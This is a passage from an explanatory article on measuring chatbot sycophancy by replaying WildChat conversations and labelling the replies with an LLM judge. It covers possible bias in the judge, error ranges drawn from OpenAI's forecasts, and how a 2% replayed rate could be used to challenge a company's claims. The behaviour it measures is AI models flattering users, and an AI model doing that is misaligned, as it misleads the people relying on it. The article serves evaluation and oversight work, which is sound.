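This close agreement doesn't show that either method predicts real-world rates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general quality, since a model that invents facts or follows instructions badly could do poorly on both. A model could also rank well overall and still flatter people, because the judge checked for any kind of problem.

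The judge may also have favoured other OpenAI models. When the researchers repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share a bias that human labels would help reveal.

### What a replayed rate of 2% would support

Suppose an outside researcher replays 100,000 WildChat conversations with a current chatbot, corrects the judge's labels using human labels, and finds a sycophancy rate of 2%. If we ignore uncertainty in the correction, the 95% interval is about 1.9% to 2.1%. It applies only to this model's replies to WildChat messages.

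OpenAI's results give a rough idea of how far the rate in real use might be from 2%.

| Error applied to the 2% forecast | Range for the real rate |
|---|---|
| 2.44, the mean error in the paper | 0.8% to 4.9% |
| About 11, which covered 95% of predictions in the post | 0.2% to 22% |

The first range shows the effect of an average error, and the real rate could easily fall outside it. The second range is a better basis for a cautious claim, but it isn't a true 95% interval for sycophancy because it is based on other behaviours and only five models.

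The errors for sycophancy could be smaller. None of the 20 behaviours in the GPT-5.4 test occurred in more than about 0.3% of real replies, and chance can cause large multiplicative errors when cases are few. If sycophancy occurred in 2% of replies, there would be about 2,000 cases, so chance would matter little. But sycophancy may depend more on personal topics and long conversations than those behaviours do, and WildChat represents such topics and conversations poorly.

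The researcher could reasonably write that the model was sycophantic in about 2% of replies to WildChat users. They could add that the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use might be between 0.2% and 22%, if sycophancy is about as predictable as the behaviours OpenAI tracked. For another company's chatbot, only the WildChat rate would have direct support. The result also wouldn't show what share of users encounter sycophancy, since replay produces a rate per reply.

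Even such a wide range can cast doubt on a company's claim. If the company said that 1% of its chatbot's replies were sycophantic, the replay would give no reason to doubt it. If it said 0.01%, the replayed rate would be 200 times as high, a far larger gap than nearly all the errors OpenAI found. The researcher could then ask the company for its definition of sycophancy and its judge's error rates, and run that judge on the replayed conversations.
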